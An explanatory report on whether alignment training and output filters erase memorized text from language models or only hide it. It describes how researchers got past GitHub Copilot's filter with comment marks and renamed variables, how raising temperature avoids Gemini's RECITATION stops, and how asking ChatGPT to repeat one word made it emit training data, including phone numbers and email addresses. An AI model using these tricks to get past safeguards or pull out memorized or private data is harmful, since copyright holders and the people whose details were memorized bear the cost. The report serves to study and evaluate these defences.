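# Do alignment training and output filters remove memorized text from language models, or only hide it?

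## What it means to hide a memorized text or to remove it

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build one by training a neural network on an enormous amount of writing, including web pages, books, news articles and computer code. Most documents contribute only slightly to the model's grasp of grammar, facts and style, but some have such a strong effect that the model can reproduce them word for word. Researchers call this memorization. It worries authors and publishers, as well as people whose email addresses and phone numbers were on pages the developers collected.

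Companies that offer these models to the public commonly train them to decline or paraphrase when a user asks for a protected text, and run separate software that checks each answer and blocks any that match such a text. Both measures reduce the amount of copied text that reaches users. Their effect on the copy inside the model is harder to determine, and even asking about it properly requires some idea of how a model stores text.

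### How a model assigns a probability to a passage

Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence of tokens, the model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine these probabilities. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, give the example "The dog barked at the". A model may give "cat" a higher probability than "chair" or "moon" because of the relationships between words in its training data.

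A separate rule, the decoding procedure, then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so the same prompt normally gives the same answer. Chat services mostly sample at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "Harry" might lead to "Potter" on one run and "Truman" on the next. The chosen token is added to the text and the computation repeats, without changing the weights.

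The chance of getting one particular passage follows directly. If $p$ is the prompt and the passage consists of the tokens $y_1$ to $y_\ell$, then

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_\ell \mid p) \;=\; \prod_{t=1}^{\ell} P(y_t \mid p,\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

The probability that a model outputs a passage is the product of the probabilities of each token given everything before it. This product shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 50-token passage comes out whole only about once in 200 tries. A long passage therefore appears regularly only if the model gives nearly every token a probability close to 1.

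Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim*, gave Llama 1 13B, a model whose weights Meta had released, the lines from *The Great Gatsby* about Tom and Daisy being careless people. The model's probability of continuing with Fitzgerald's exact words was 0.1431, or about one try in seven. If the continuation had the usual test length of 50 tokens, that is roughly 0.96 per token.

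### Which stages change the weights

In pretraining, the developer trains the network on the large text corpus to produce a base model. A base model continues whatever text it gets, so if it gets the first half of a paragraph, it writes a second half. In alignment training, the developer then trains the base model further, on instructions paired with good answers and on people's preferences between answers, until it behaves like a helpful assistant.

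Alignment training makes memorized text harder to look for, according to *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023). A chat model begins its reply after a marker that opens the assistant's turn, so a user can no longer make it directly continue an arbitrary string. Developers also train it to refuse some requests.

Alignment training changes a model's weights, because it is a kind of fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. An output filter is separate software that leaves the weights unchanged. It might, for instance, compare each answer with a database of copyrighted works before passing it on. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) lists output filters among the safeguards of the wider system, together with input filters, which block certain prompts before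 they reach the model. The model's probabilities stay the same if the filter is switched off or the same weights are run on another machine.

An output filter can only hide a memorized text, because it runs outside the model and can't remove anything from the weights. Alignment training does change the weights, so it could in principle erase a text. But the weights can change a great deal without erasing it, and the model may only have learned to begin its replies differently.

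### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

Cooper and Grimmelmann wrote their definitions for lawyers, who had been using "memorize" in several senses. They say a model has memorized a piece of training data when a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it can be reconstructed from the model. Any means of reconstruction counts, including means that nobody has invented yet. Extraction is narrower, and happens when a user deliberately prompts the model for such a copy and gets it. Regurgitation happens whenever the model outputs such a copy, whether or not the user wanted it.

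Memorization is therefore a property that the weights acquire in training, while extraction and regurgitation are things that happen when somebody uses the model. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare Google Books. Google holds scans of whole books and shows searchers snippets an eighth of a page long, and it permanently withholds one snippet on each page and one full page in every ten. Searchers will never see the withheld pages, which are in the database all the same. (Whether a model that holds a book this way is itself a "copy" of it in the legal sense is a further question, for courts.)

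Language models complete some texts and fail on others, and the difference has to come from the weights. This answers the objection that the prompt supplies all of the text. In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft, with examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles at length. The economist Tyler Cowen responded with a joke that you could also "find" the day's lead article in a toothpick by measuring it in the right units and converting the digits into English, and asked whether the *Times* should sue the toothpick company. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that this procedure finds every possible text equally well, because the instructions for reading the toothpick already contain the article.

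A model's output of a passage is evidence that it memorized the passage only if the prompt doesn't contain it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) asked the chat version of OLMo 2 32B, a model with a public training corpus, to repeat passages supplied in the prompt. The model repeated 3,000 passages from its training data at the same rate as 3,000 passages it had never seen.

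Lemley and Cooper describe a much better pair of examples, both from the non-chat version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Given a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the model generated a near-exact copy of the entire 304-page book. Memorization is the only sensible explanation. A similar procedure on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data, produced a plausible story that wasn't Kadrey's, although the model did supply the hero's name, which the prompt had left out. We can conclude much less from this failure, because another prompt or decoding procedure might have worked better. Lemley and Cooper say explicitly that a failed extraction doesn't show that a text is absent from the model.

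### What counts as a match

How much memorization a tester finds depends on whether the tester has the training data. Nasr and colleagues call a text *discoverably* memorized if the model completes it when given the true preceding passage from the training data. They call it *extractably* memorized if someone without access to the training data can construct a prompt that produces it. A developer can test its own model for discoverable memorization, while extractable memorization concerns what outsiders can obtain.

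The two tests find only some of the same text. Nasr and colleagues took a set of training sequences for GPT-Neo 6B, an open model, and compared the discoverable ones with several hundred billion tokens that the model produced when prompted with random snippets of Wikipedia. Of the 5,010 discoverable sequences, 1,799 appeared in this output. The output also contained 618 sequences that the discoverable test had missed, perhaps because that test looked only at the greedy continuation. A model that passes one test may therefore still have memorized text that the other would find.

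Both tests also need a minimum match length to exclude coincidences, usually 50 tokens. Nasr and colleagues chose this threshold by checking news articles that were certain to postdate the largest training datasets. Excluding direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens. They doubled that to be safe and discarded degenerate strings such as repeated spaces and lists of numbers.

Later evidence supports the caution. Cooper and colleagues gave the base version of OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training period and of 5,000 passages from entries dated after its training cutoff. When a 10-token match counted as a success, the model completed 7.54 percent of the training passages, but the newer passages gave an estimated false-positive rate of 1.84 percent, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction was just predictable prose. With a 50-token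 match, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 percent, and the 0.04 came from a single passage that the model had probably seen in some form.

The same researchers found that, even without safeguards, a model can store much more of a book than ordinary sampling would reproduce. They scored every 50-token window of *The Da Vinci Code* under Llama 3.1 70B and set the threshold at the highest score in a newer book by the same author, which the model could not have trained on. Windows above the threshold, which showed a measurable trace of the book in the weights, covered 68.5 percent of the text. Windows that would almost certainly appear word for word within 100,000 attempts covered 12.3 percent. For this reason, Cooper and colleagues would reserve "extractable" for text that a realistic number of queries produces.

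### Suppression and removal

A safeguard *suppresses* a memorized text if it makes the text less likely to come out in some settings, whether or not the weights change. It *removes* the text if it changes the weights so that the text is no easier to recover than from a reference model, which the developer trained in the same way but without that text. The standard is a reference model rather than zero probability because any model gives any string some tiny probability, and a model that never saw a poem can still guess a rhyme.

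A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much hiding a text can differ from removing it. Suppose a base model has memorized a 50-token passage and gives each token in it a probability of 0.98. It then produces the whole passage with probability $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$. Suppose alignment training makes the chat model refuse 999 requests in 1,000 and otherwise continue exactly as the base model would. Suppose also that a reference model, which has not memorized the passage, gives each correct token an average probability of 0.3.

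| Model | Chance of the passage per request | Requests needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.36 | about 3 |
| Chat model that refuses 999 times in 1,000 | 0.00036 | about 2,700 |
| Reference model | 7 × 10⁻²⁷ | about 10²⁶ |

The very small figure for the reference model is realistic. Cooper and colleagues scored recent books that Llama 3.1 70B could not have trained on. Excluding quotations from older works, the most predictable 50-token window in each book had a probability between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. An ordinary passage would have an even lower probability.

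A user who asks ten times will almost certainly conclude that the model doesn't know the passage. But the refusal has cut the odds by only a factor of a thousand, and the chat model is still about 10²² times likelier than the reference model to produce the text. The token probabilities of 0.98 are unchanged, so anyone who gets past the refusal again has a one in three chance of getting the passage.

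Adding an exact-match output filter to the model blocks every verbatim copy of the passage but leaves the weights unchanged. The filtered system therefore outputs the passage less often than a model that never saw it, which could still produce it by chance. So even a copying rate of zero doesn't show whether the text was removed or only suppressed.

The example assumes that alignment training leaves the 0.98s unchanged, which is the point in dispute. Alignment training adjusts the weights that produce those probabilities, and it may well lower some of them, more for some texts than for others. If it lowered the average from 0.98 to 0.9, the passage would be about 70 times less likely even with no refusal, but still far more likely than under the reference model. We need evidence about actual models to tell where a given text ends up on that scale.

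For each safeguard, the question is whether it suppresses a memorized text or removes it, and how an outsider could tell. Outsiders usually have trouble telling, because a company that sells access to a chat model normally keeps its weights and training data private, and nobody is likely to have trained a reference model without the book in question. An outsider can still change something about how the model runs, in a way that could not itself have supplied the text, and see whether the model then produces it. If it does, the text was in the weights all along. If it doesn't, the text may be gone, or the outsider may not have found the right change.

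## GitHub Copilot's filter and text that is almost verbatim

An output filter is the easiest safeguard to test because it doesn't change the model's weights. If the model still contains the memorized text, the right prompt should make it produce a copy that the filter doesn't match. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, tested this on GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests the next lines of a program while a programmer types. Copilot then ran on Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code that programmers had published on GitHub.

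GitHub added an option to block suggestions matching public code in June 2022, according to GitHub's *Preview* (2022). With the option on, Copilot compared each suggestion and the code around it with the public code on GitHub. If it found a match of about 150 characters, ignoring spaces and line breaks, it withheld the suggestion. In its FAQ at the time, GitHub promised to catch "matches or near matches".

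### The same routine in French

The main test case was the "fast inverse square root", a short routine from the video game *Quake*. It estimates $1/\sqrt{x}$ by treating the bits of a number as an integer, halving that integer and subtracting the result from the constant 0x5f3759df. The routine is a good test because a programmer who had never seen the code would be very unlikely to write that constant.

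When Ippolito and colleagues typed the routine's opening with the option on, Copilot stopped before completing it, as GitHub intended. They then started the prompt with "#", which marks a comment in Python but not in C, the routine's language. Copilot wrote out the whole routine with a "#" in front of every line. When they gave the variables French names, such as "nombre" for "number", Copilot kept the French names and reproduced the calculation line by line, including the constant. Spanish names also worked, as did putting an underscore in front of each name. The researchers got similar results with quicksort, a standard sorting routine.

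The French version differs from the original in its function name, "Q_sqrt" instead of "Q_rsqrt", and in its last line, which multiplies the result by "nombre". Since $x \cdot 1/\sqrt{x} = \sqrt{x}$, the function returns an ordinary square root instead of an inverse one, as the new name implies. The model combined a memorized calculation with a sensible adaptation to the prompt, and a definition of memorization that requires an exact match does not cover this combination.

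The constant can't have come from a comment mark and some French words, so the routine must have been in the weights while the filter was blocking it. This example is weak evidence of how much other code Codex had memorized, because programmers have copied this routine widely online. The researchers couldn't measure that directly, since neither Copilot's training set nor the exact workings of its filter were public.

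### A stricter filter, one token at a time

The French trick might only have shown that GitHub's filter was weak. So Ippolito and colleagues built a much stricter filter, MemFree, and ran it on GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile, a public corpus of about 800 GB of text.

They assumed that Copilot's filter worked by letting the model finish a suggestion, comparing it with the stored code and rejecting any match. One drawback of this approach is that a model which gives a memorized passage a probability close to 1 will produce the same passage on every retry, so the user gets nothing. MemFree instead checks for matches while the model is writing:

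1. The model computes the probability of every possible next token, as usual.
2. MemFree joins the most probable token to the nine before it and looks up the resulting string of ten tokens, a 10-gram, in a list of 10-grams from the training data.
3. If the list contains the string, MemFree rules that token out and tries the next most probable one, until a token passes.
4. The model adds this token to the text and goes on to the next.

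Only the newest 10-gram needs a lookup at each step, because MemFree has already checked the earlier ones.

The list is a Bloom filter, a data structure that records which items belong to a set without storing the items themselves. It is a long row of bits, all 0 at the start. To add a 10-gram, the program runs it through seven hash functions, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a 10-gram, the program computes its positions again and checks those bits. If any of them is 0, the 10-gram is not in the set. If all of them are 1, it probably is, though other 10-grams may have set the same bits.

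A Bloom filter therefore never misses an item that somebody added to it, but it sometimes reports one that nobody added. For $N$ items and a false-positive rate $f$, it needs

$$m = \frac{-N \ln f}{(\ln 2)^2}$$

bits. At the 1 percent rate that the researchers used, this comes to about 9.6 bits per 10-gram, however long the 10-gram is.

They also saved space by including only the 10-grams that occur at least ten times in the Pile, because models memorize repeated text most readily. The filter took up 1.6 GB, enough by the formula for about 1.3 billion 10-grams. A filter holding every 10-gram in the Pile would have needed 40.5 GB. A single processor core can do 10,000 lookups in about 50 milliseconds.

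By its own definition MemFree was close to perfect. The largest GPT-Neo model, with 6 billion parameters, had reproduced more than 12,000 test passages word for word. With MemFree it reproduced four, all of which occurred fewer than ten times in the Pile and so weren't on the list. (The guarantee against misses covers only what the developer puts in.)

A ten-token limit is so strict that it blocks "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog" and even the single word "supercalifragilisticexpialidocious", which the model splits into at least ten tokens. The researchers suggest that a developer could match longer strings, or exempt sources it is willing to let the model quote, such as Wikipedia and legal documents.

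### Why near-copies still got through

MemFree only rules out one token at a time, and the model takes the next best. Suppose the model is reciting a passage and MemFree forces it to change one token. Each of the next nine 10-grams includes the changed token, so none of them is likely to be on the list, and the model can return to the original text. The words around the change still identify the passage, so the memorized continuation keeps its high probability. After those nine 10-grams, MemFree has to force another change, and the pattern repeats.

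Changing one token in ten is enough to pass the filter, so a 50-token continuation can pass with 45 of its tokens intact. Most of the 6,000 test generations of that length needed fewer than five changes.

The substitutions are often trivial. In a passage about lead ammunition and condors, the model was about to write "California Department of Fish and Wildlife". MemFree blocked "Wildlife" and then the next choice, "Game", so the model produced the tokens "Wild" and "ife", which spell "Wildife". It then gave the agency's correct abbreviation. In other outputs, the model changed a capital letter, turned a singular into a plural or used a synonym.

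Copilot's filter let through almost verbatim text even without any trick in the prompt. Ippolito and colleagues prompted Copilot with unmodified passages that occur very often in the Pile, and some continuations got past the filter because they contained small mistakes. When given the notice that accompanies software under the GNU General Public License, Copilot continued it almost correctly but misspelled "redistribute" and wrote "as" and "or" in capitals. Other continuations differed from the original only in their spacing, even though the filter supposedly ignored spacing. The researchers guessed that the model had replaced tabs with spaces.

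MemFree did make outputs much less similar to the training text on average, for all four sizes of GPT-Neo. Some outputs were still near-copies, but some of these are weak evidence of memorization. In a random sample of the closest ones, most were repetitive or consisted of lists of numbers, and any competent model can continue a list like "293. 294. 295." without having memorized the page. Stronger evidence comes from continuations that nobody could work out, like the inverse square root constant.

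### How close a near-copy has to be

Ippolito and colleagues counted a continuation as approximately memorized if its BLEU score against the true text was above 0.75. BLEU comes from machine translation research and runs from 0 to 1. It measures how much two texts overlap in single words and in sequences of two, three and four words. On models without any filter, this method found up to twice as many memorized passages as exact matching did, and a filter that looked only for exact copies would have let all the extra ones through.

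The researchers picked the threshold by reading examples, and they warned that it might count too many passages or too few, and that a human judge might not see copying in every case. But in an appendix they report that every example they read above 0.75 showed unambiguous memorization, as did some below it. One output just above the threshold, at 0.79, was a slightly garbled version of the lyrics to "Moves Like Jagger", which most readers would call a copy. So the threshold seems more likely to miss copying than to flag text that isn't copied, at least for prose and lyrics.

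A check based on BLEU would do worse on code with French variable names. BLEU counts shared words, so a routine with every variable renamed would lose many of its matches, although a programmer would recognise it immediately. Ippolito and colleagues make the same point about counting edits. They expect that anyone who tries to list every possible change of style in advance will always be behind, and will fall further behind as models improve.

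They also tested whether other models could carry a memorized text through a change of style. They gave two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 the first 100 words of well-known documents, first as written and then with doubled spaces, in lower case or in capitals. Neither version had a filter, so the test shows only what a filter would have had to catch. This is how many of 42 open-source licences each version continued with a BLEU score of at least 0.75:

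| Style of the prompt | GPT-3, original version | GPT-3, second version |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 23 | 30 |
| Lower case | 14 | 25 |
| Doubled spaces | 8 | 25 |
| Capitals | 1 | 13 |

Licences are an extreme case because the same text accompanies a huge number of programs. With the openings of 77 novels, the two versions succeeded on only 9 and 7 as written, and on none in capitals.

### Counting near-copies by probability

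The MemFree experiments tested only greedy continuations. A chat service that samples its output might produce any of several near-copies, and their combined probability is what matters to a user.

Llama 1 13B gives the exact lines about careless people from *The Great Gatsby* a probability of 0.1431. Cooper and colleagues point out that the greedy continuation has a slightly higher probability, 0.1477, and differs only in ending with an ellipsis instead of a full stop. A tester who checked only the greedy continuation for an exact match would record the passage as not extracted.

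Adding up the probabilities of all the near-copies of a passage is hard because there are so many. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, count a continuation as near-verbatim if at most five token edits (insertions, deletions or substitutions) would turn it into the original. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants within just two substitutions. Sampling also takes a lot of computation, because a reliable estimate for a passage that the model produces one time in a thousand requires about 100,000 samples.

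Almost all of the trillion variants have practically no chance of appearing, so their method searches only for the likely ones. The program starts from the true preceding text and keeps a "beam" of the 20 most probable partial continuations. At each step it extends each of them with its 40 most probable next tokens and keeps the best 20 of the resulting 800 candidates. It skips this cut at the last step, which leaves up to 800 finished continuations with their exact probabilities. It then discards those more than five edits from the original and adds up the probabilities of the rest.

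The total is a lower bound, since the program may have dropped some near-copies, but finding it takes only about as much computation as generating 20 samples. In a check on one *Gatsby* passage with Llama 2 7B, the total was 89 percent of the probability that the researchers estimated from 10,000 samples.

Such a narrow search can work because a memorized passage consists mostly of the model's first-choice tokens. For a 50-token continuation to have a probability of at least 0.001, its tokens must average about 0.87 each. A token that isn't the model's first choice has a probability of at most one half, and $0.5^{10}$ is below 0.001. So the continuation can depart from the first choice at no more than nine of its 50 steps, and the beam is very likely to contain it.

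For the careless-people passage, the method gives a near-verbatim probability of at least 0.716, five times the exact text's probability of 0.143. Suppose an exact-match filter rejected Fitzgerald's exact words and sampled again whenever they came up. The remaining near-copies have a probability of at least $0.716 - 0.143 = 0.573$, out of the $0.857$ left after excluding the exact text. The user would still get a near-copy at least 67 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent without the filter.

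Few passages are as well memorized as that one. Cooper and colleagues therefore also measured how often extraction succeeds across 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B:

| What counts as extracted | Exact match only | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| The greedy continuation matches | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| The model produces a match with probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

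The usual test (top left) finds less than a quarter as much as the most inclusive one. The 2.57 percent is again a lower bound, and the rate was close to zero on 5,000 Wikipedia passages written after the model was trained. These rates are low enough to be of little concern for a filter, but Wikipedia is a large and varied source, and the results for a single famous book are different.

Llama 2 7B had 76 passages from *The Great Gatsby* that reached the 0.001 threshold only when near-copies were counted, and Llama 2 70B had 1,606. For 1,289 of the 1,606, a verbatim test would have measured a probability of zero, because at some point the correct token was not among the 40 that the sampler could choose from. Yet the 1,606 passages had an average near-verbatim probability of 0.086, and one reached 0.863.

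Some of these would not get past a real filter. A typical edit was an extra space after a dash, as in "money— that", and a filter that ignores spacing would treat that as an exact match. MemFree is stricter. A 50-token copy with four or fewer substitutions must contain at least ten original tokens in a row, and MemFree would block that run if it were on the list. Five evenly spaced substitutions are the fewest that get through. Cooper and colleagues allow up to five, so such a copy still counts as near-verbatim by their measure.

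### Filters in products now

Copilot users can still choose to "Allow" or "Block" suggestions that match public code. GitHub's settings guide says that in most Copilot products, Block will hide a suggestion that is "a match, or a near match". *Establishing trust in using GitHub Copilot*, a guide by GitHub vice president Salva, puts the threshold at 65 lexemes, the smallest meaningful units of code, such as a name, a number or a bracket. Comparing lexemes ignores differences in spacing. But a renamed variable is a new lexeme, and the phrase "near match" doesn't make clear whether GitHub counts it as the same. The 2022 results may not hold for the current filter.

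The filter also compares suggestions only with GitHub's index of public repositories on its own site, which it refreshes every few months. The index leaves out private repositories and code published elsewhere, and it may leave out repositories that their owners deleted before the last refresh. If a programmer takes code down after a model has trained on it, the model's weights don't change, but the filter may lose the entry that would have caught a copy.

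Since 2023 GitHub has also offered an alternative to blocking, which shows developers the repositories where a matching suggestion appears so that they can check the licence and decide whether to use the code (GitHub, 2023). Some newer products offer only this option. Copilot's coding agent works through whole tasks in the background. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026), the agent doesn't support Block, so it writes matching code and flags it in a log even if the customer has chosen that setting. In August 2026 GitHub still listed two of Copilot's eight surfaces, the places where people use it, as able to annotate matches but not block them.

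Google's Gemini models have a filter that applies to text in general. Gemini's API returns the reason each output ended, and one possible reason is "RECITATION". According to Google's documentation, as quoted by Halas in *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*, this means that the output stopped because the content potentially contains copyright violations. Halas had asked Gemini to translate or modify text from Halas's own website, and Gemini listed pages of that website as its sources. A reply on Google's developer forum offered no way to register as the owner.

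Other developers have reported similar trouble there. In *RECITATION just started out the blue*, Martin_Phee describes processing thousands of public documents from the US Food and Drug Administration when the stops began, with a patent application listed as the source. Another post, *finishReason*, describes a legal assistant running on a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, whose answers broke off when users uploaded their own contracts and police reports.

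A handful of complaints can't show how often this happens, but they do show that a RECITATION stop is poor evidence of what a model has memorized, because the model may have been copying from the document in the prompt. Replies to the first two posts recommend raising the temperature, which makes the model choose less probable tokens more often. If the filter depends on close matches, this works much like MemFree's forced substitutions, changing a word here and there until the text no longer matches. That is harmless when somebody is translating their own website, but anyone else can change the setting too.

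### What a filter can fairly claim

The companies have a good answer to much of this. They offer a filter as a limit on what users see, and they claim nothing about the weights. Most programmers never ask for C code with French variable names, and anyone who types the opening of the *Quake* routine to extract the rest could look up the code instead.

Copying in ordinary use also seems to be uncommon. Before the filter existed, GitHub (2021) searched 453,780 Python suggestions from an internal trial for code that the model might have quoted. GitHub now says that under one percent of Copilot's suggestions match public code. A filter seems useful against those matches, since MemFree cut verbatim copies from over 12,000 to four. Ippolito and colleagues call defences against verbatim copying necessary but not sufficient.

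GitHub also promises to defend business customers in court if they set the filter to Block and somebody brings a copyright claim over an unmodified suggestion. It later extended this protection to customers who use code referencing instead. The company presumably expects few successful claims. That is some evidence that the remaining copying is either rare or hard to prove, but it doesn't show which.

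This defence is weaker when near-copies appear without anyone trying to get them, as with the licence notice. It's also weaker for private information, because changing the punctuation in a phone number doesn't change the number.

Some of the reassurance does concern the weights. In *Demystifying GitHub Copilot Security Controls*, a post on a Microsoft developer blog, jorgebalderas (2025) answers the worry about copying by quoting a statement that Copilot's models "do not contain any code", and presents the filter as an additional layer of protection. The weights hold no source files, but under Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, Codex had memorized the inverse square root routine, since a user could reconstruct it almost exactly. The 2022 test doesn't show whether the same is true of the models behind Copilot today.

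## ChatGPT in 2023: training text that appeared when the chat behaviour broke down

Unlike Copilot's filter, alignment training changes the model's weights, but it did not remove all the memorized text from gpt-3.5-turbo, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sold to developers. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues found a kind of request that made the model stop behaving like a chatbot and produce passages from its training data. The usual tests had turned up almost no copied text, which made it look as if alignment training had removed nearly everything the model had memorized.

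### A chat model that looked safe

The researchers first measured how much memorized text models produce without alignment training. They gave 17 models with public weights random five-token snippets of Wikipedia to continue and collected a billion tokens of output from each. Then they calculated the share of tokens that were part of a 50-token run found word for word in known training text.

For the nine models with public training data, the share of output that was memorized ranged from 0.16 percent for the smallest GPT-Neo to 1.44 percent for RedPajama 7B. For the eight other models, it was between 0.03 and 0.79 percent. Over a billion tokens of output, each of the nine produced between several hundred thousand and several million different memorized 50-token sequences. Earlier researchers had used much the same prompts on OpenAI's GPT-2, and their method worked far better than they could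 verify. They confirmed only 600 memorized examples because they had to look up each candidate by hand.

A chat model won't simply continue a snippet of text, so Nasr and colleagues asked gpt-3.5-turbo to repeat each snippet and then continue it. In one typical reply, it copied the snippet and then offered to help. When given the start of a sentence about how many people work for the BBC, it replied that the researchers hadn't provided the complete information, though they later showed that it had memorized that passage. Of the 50 million tokens it produced, only 0.02 percent belonged to a run of copied text.

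The researchers wrote that ChatGPT appeared about 50 times more private than any earlier model. That slightly overstates the difference, since the smallest model they tested, a version of Meta's OPT, had scored 0.031 percent. But OPT is a weak model, and larger models generally emit more memorized text.

The chat model might have memorized very little, or it might have memorized as much as any other large model and learned in alignment training not to show it. OpenAI also sold a related model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which follows instructions but doesn't hold conversations. The researchers presumed that it was of similar size and much closer to a base model. The instruct model scored 0.85 percent, about 40 times as high as the chat model, which favoured the second explanation. This evidence wasn't conclusive, because OpenAI had not published how it made either model, and the two could have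 differed in their pretraining.

### What endless repetition did

The researchers broke the chat behaviour by asking the model to repeat a single word endlessly. It did so several hundred times and then began producing unrelated text, a change they call divergence. Most of this text was nonsense, but a small fraction of the replies contained passages copied exactly from the web.

The memorized share of the output was now about 150 times as large as with the Wikipedia snippets and three times as large as the instruct model had reached. In the strongest configuration, over five percent of ChatGPT's output was direct copies of its training data at least 50 tokens long, according to *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the researchers' post for general readers.

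The most effective word drew out training text 164 times as often as the least effective. Only single-token words worked. When a word took two or more tokens, the model either kept repeating it or replied that continuing would not be productive.

Several hundred of the copied passages were longer than 1,000 characters, and the longest, a website's terms of service, was more than 4,000. The output included paragraphs from novels, the whole of Poe's "The Raven", the full abstract of a paper in *Nature*, a lot of JavaScript, web addresses containing random strings, and an exact bitcoin address. Like the constant in the *Quake* routine, the random strings and the bitcoin address are the best evidence of memorization, because nobody could guess them from a prompt of one ordinary word.

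### Checking the output against nine terabytes of text

OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's training data secret, so the researchers could not check the passages against it. Instead, they merged four public training corpora (the Pile, RefinedWeb, RedPajama and Dolma) and removed duplicate documents, which left 9 terabytes of mostly web text. They counted a passage as memorized if it contained a run of 50 tokens that also appeared in this collection.

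Searching that much text for every possible 50-token run would take far too long without an index. The researchers used a suffix array, which is a sorted list of every ending of a text. For the word "banana" the list is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". Every string in the text begins one of these endings, so a program can look for "nan" by checking the middle of the list, deciding which half "nan" would fall in, and repeating the step on that half. A list of nine trillion entries would need only about 43 steps. The index took up 45 terabytes. The researchers split it into 32 parts and loaded them into memory one after another, and the whole job took three weeks on one large machine.

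A match that long is strong evidence that the model saw the text in training. Output without a match may still be copied, because ChatGPT's training data surely contained text that is missing from the four corpora, and an exact search misses a copy with one changed word. The count is therefore a lower bound on what the model copied.

To see how much the corpus search missed, the researchers searched Google by hand for 494 outputs. They found 150 online, while the corpus search had found 70. Part of that difference comes from the manual search's looser standard, which accepted near-copies. The researchers also estimated that doubling the corpus would turn up about 20 percent more memorized text.

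The 2023 preprint reports more than 10,000 different memorized passages from \$200 worth of queries, or less than two cents per passage. The later conference version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reports 27,171 for the same \$200, although its introduction still gives "more than 10,000".

Both figures depend on the budget. More than 93 percent of the passages came out only once, which suggests that most further finds would also have been new. Good–Turing estimation, which predicts how many items remain unseen from how often each has appeared so far, gave a lower bound of 1.5 million different 50-token sequences. The researchers advise against relying on this estimate, because the same method needed 500 million examples from GPT-Neo before its estimates settled. They preferred to assume that ChatGPT's total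 would grow with more queries roughly as GPT-Neo's had, which gives hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte of training text. This is a guess based on a different model, and the evidence supports only the conclusion that \$200 of queries extracted far from all the training text that could be extracted.

### Personal data in the output

One diverging reply ended in somebody's email signature, with contact details. To measure how common this was, the researchers searched 15,000 replies for patterns that look like phone numbers or addresses, used a language model to flag other personal details such as names with birthdays, and looked each one up in the corpus. The preprint reports that 16.9 percent of the replies contained personal information that the model had memorized. Of the replies that seemed to contain personal information, 85.8 percent contained real personal information.

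The 2025 version counts only phone numbers and email addresses, which it finds by pattern matching in 1,455 of 15,309 diverging replies, or 9.5 percent. It warns that this method makes mistakes. The two figures measure different things, so I would not read the lower one as a correction of the higher. Both cover only replies in which the chat behaviour had already broken down, so neither measures how often an ordinary ChatGPT user would have seen a stranger's phone number.

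### The same 1,000 passages in two models

The repetition request shows that some memorized text survived alignment training. It is a poor way to check how well the ordinary tests work, because nobody can choose which passage the model outputs. But it gave the researchers a list of passages that were certainly in the chat model's weights, which outsiders had previously lacked.

They took the 1,000 longest and tested each for discoverable memorization, giving the model everything but the last 50 tokens. They did this with the chat model and then with its instruct sibling:

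| Model | Exact completion | Exact or within about five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo (chat) | 3.5% | 7.5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 75% | 84% |

The chat model failed to complete more than 90 percent of the passages that it had produced in reply to a different request. The instruct model completed three quarters of the same passages, although it had produced none of them.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that the passages both models had memorized must come from their shared pretraining, since OpenAI had probably fine-tuned the two on different data. They also conclude that the chat model's later tuning did not remove these passages. Their explanation is that pretraining often lasts orders of magnitude longer than fine-tuning, and a model may need several passes over other data before it forgets a text.

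In this report's terms, alignment training had suppressed the 1,000 passages without removing them. Nobody has a reference model for ChatGPT, but none is needed to show that it memorized a bitcoin address or a 4,000-character terms of service page, because a model that never saw that text would have practically no chance of producing it.

The test can't measure how much memorized text alignment training erased. The list includes only passages that the chat model produced, so it leaves out any that the tuning had erased from the weights. As the researchers collected more output, new memorized sequences turned up at a similar rate from both models, which is some indirect evidence that little was erased. But the researchers had prompted the two models in different ways, so this comparison is rough.

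### What an audit of the chat model would have found

An auditor who had OpenAI's full training data but could test only the chat model would naturally have given the model the beginnings of training documents and counted the completions. On these 1,000 passages, the auditor would have recorded 35 successes and missed the other 965.

The result was the opposite on GPT-Neo 6B, where prompting with true beginnings had found about twice as much memorized text as random prompting. Researchers had treated the test with true beginnings as a rough upper limit on what an outsider could extract, but it doesn't give even a rough limit for a chat model.

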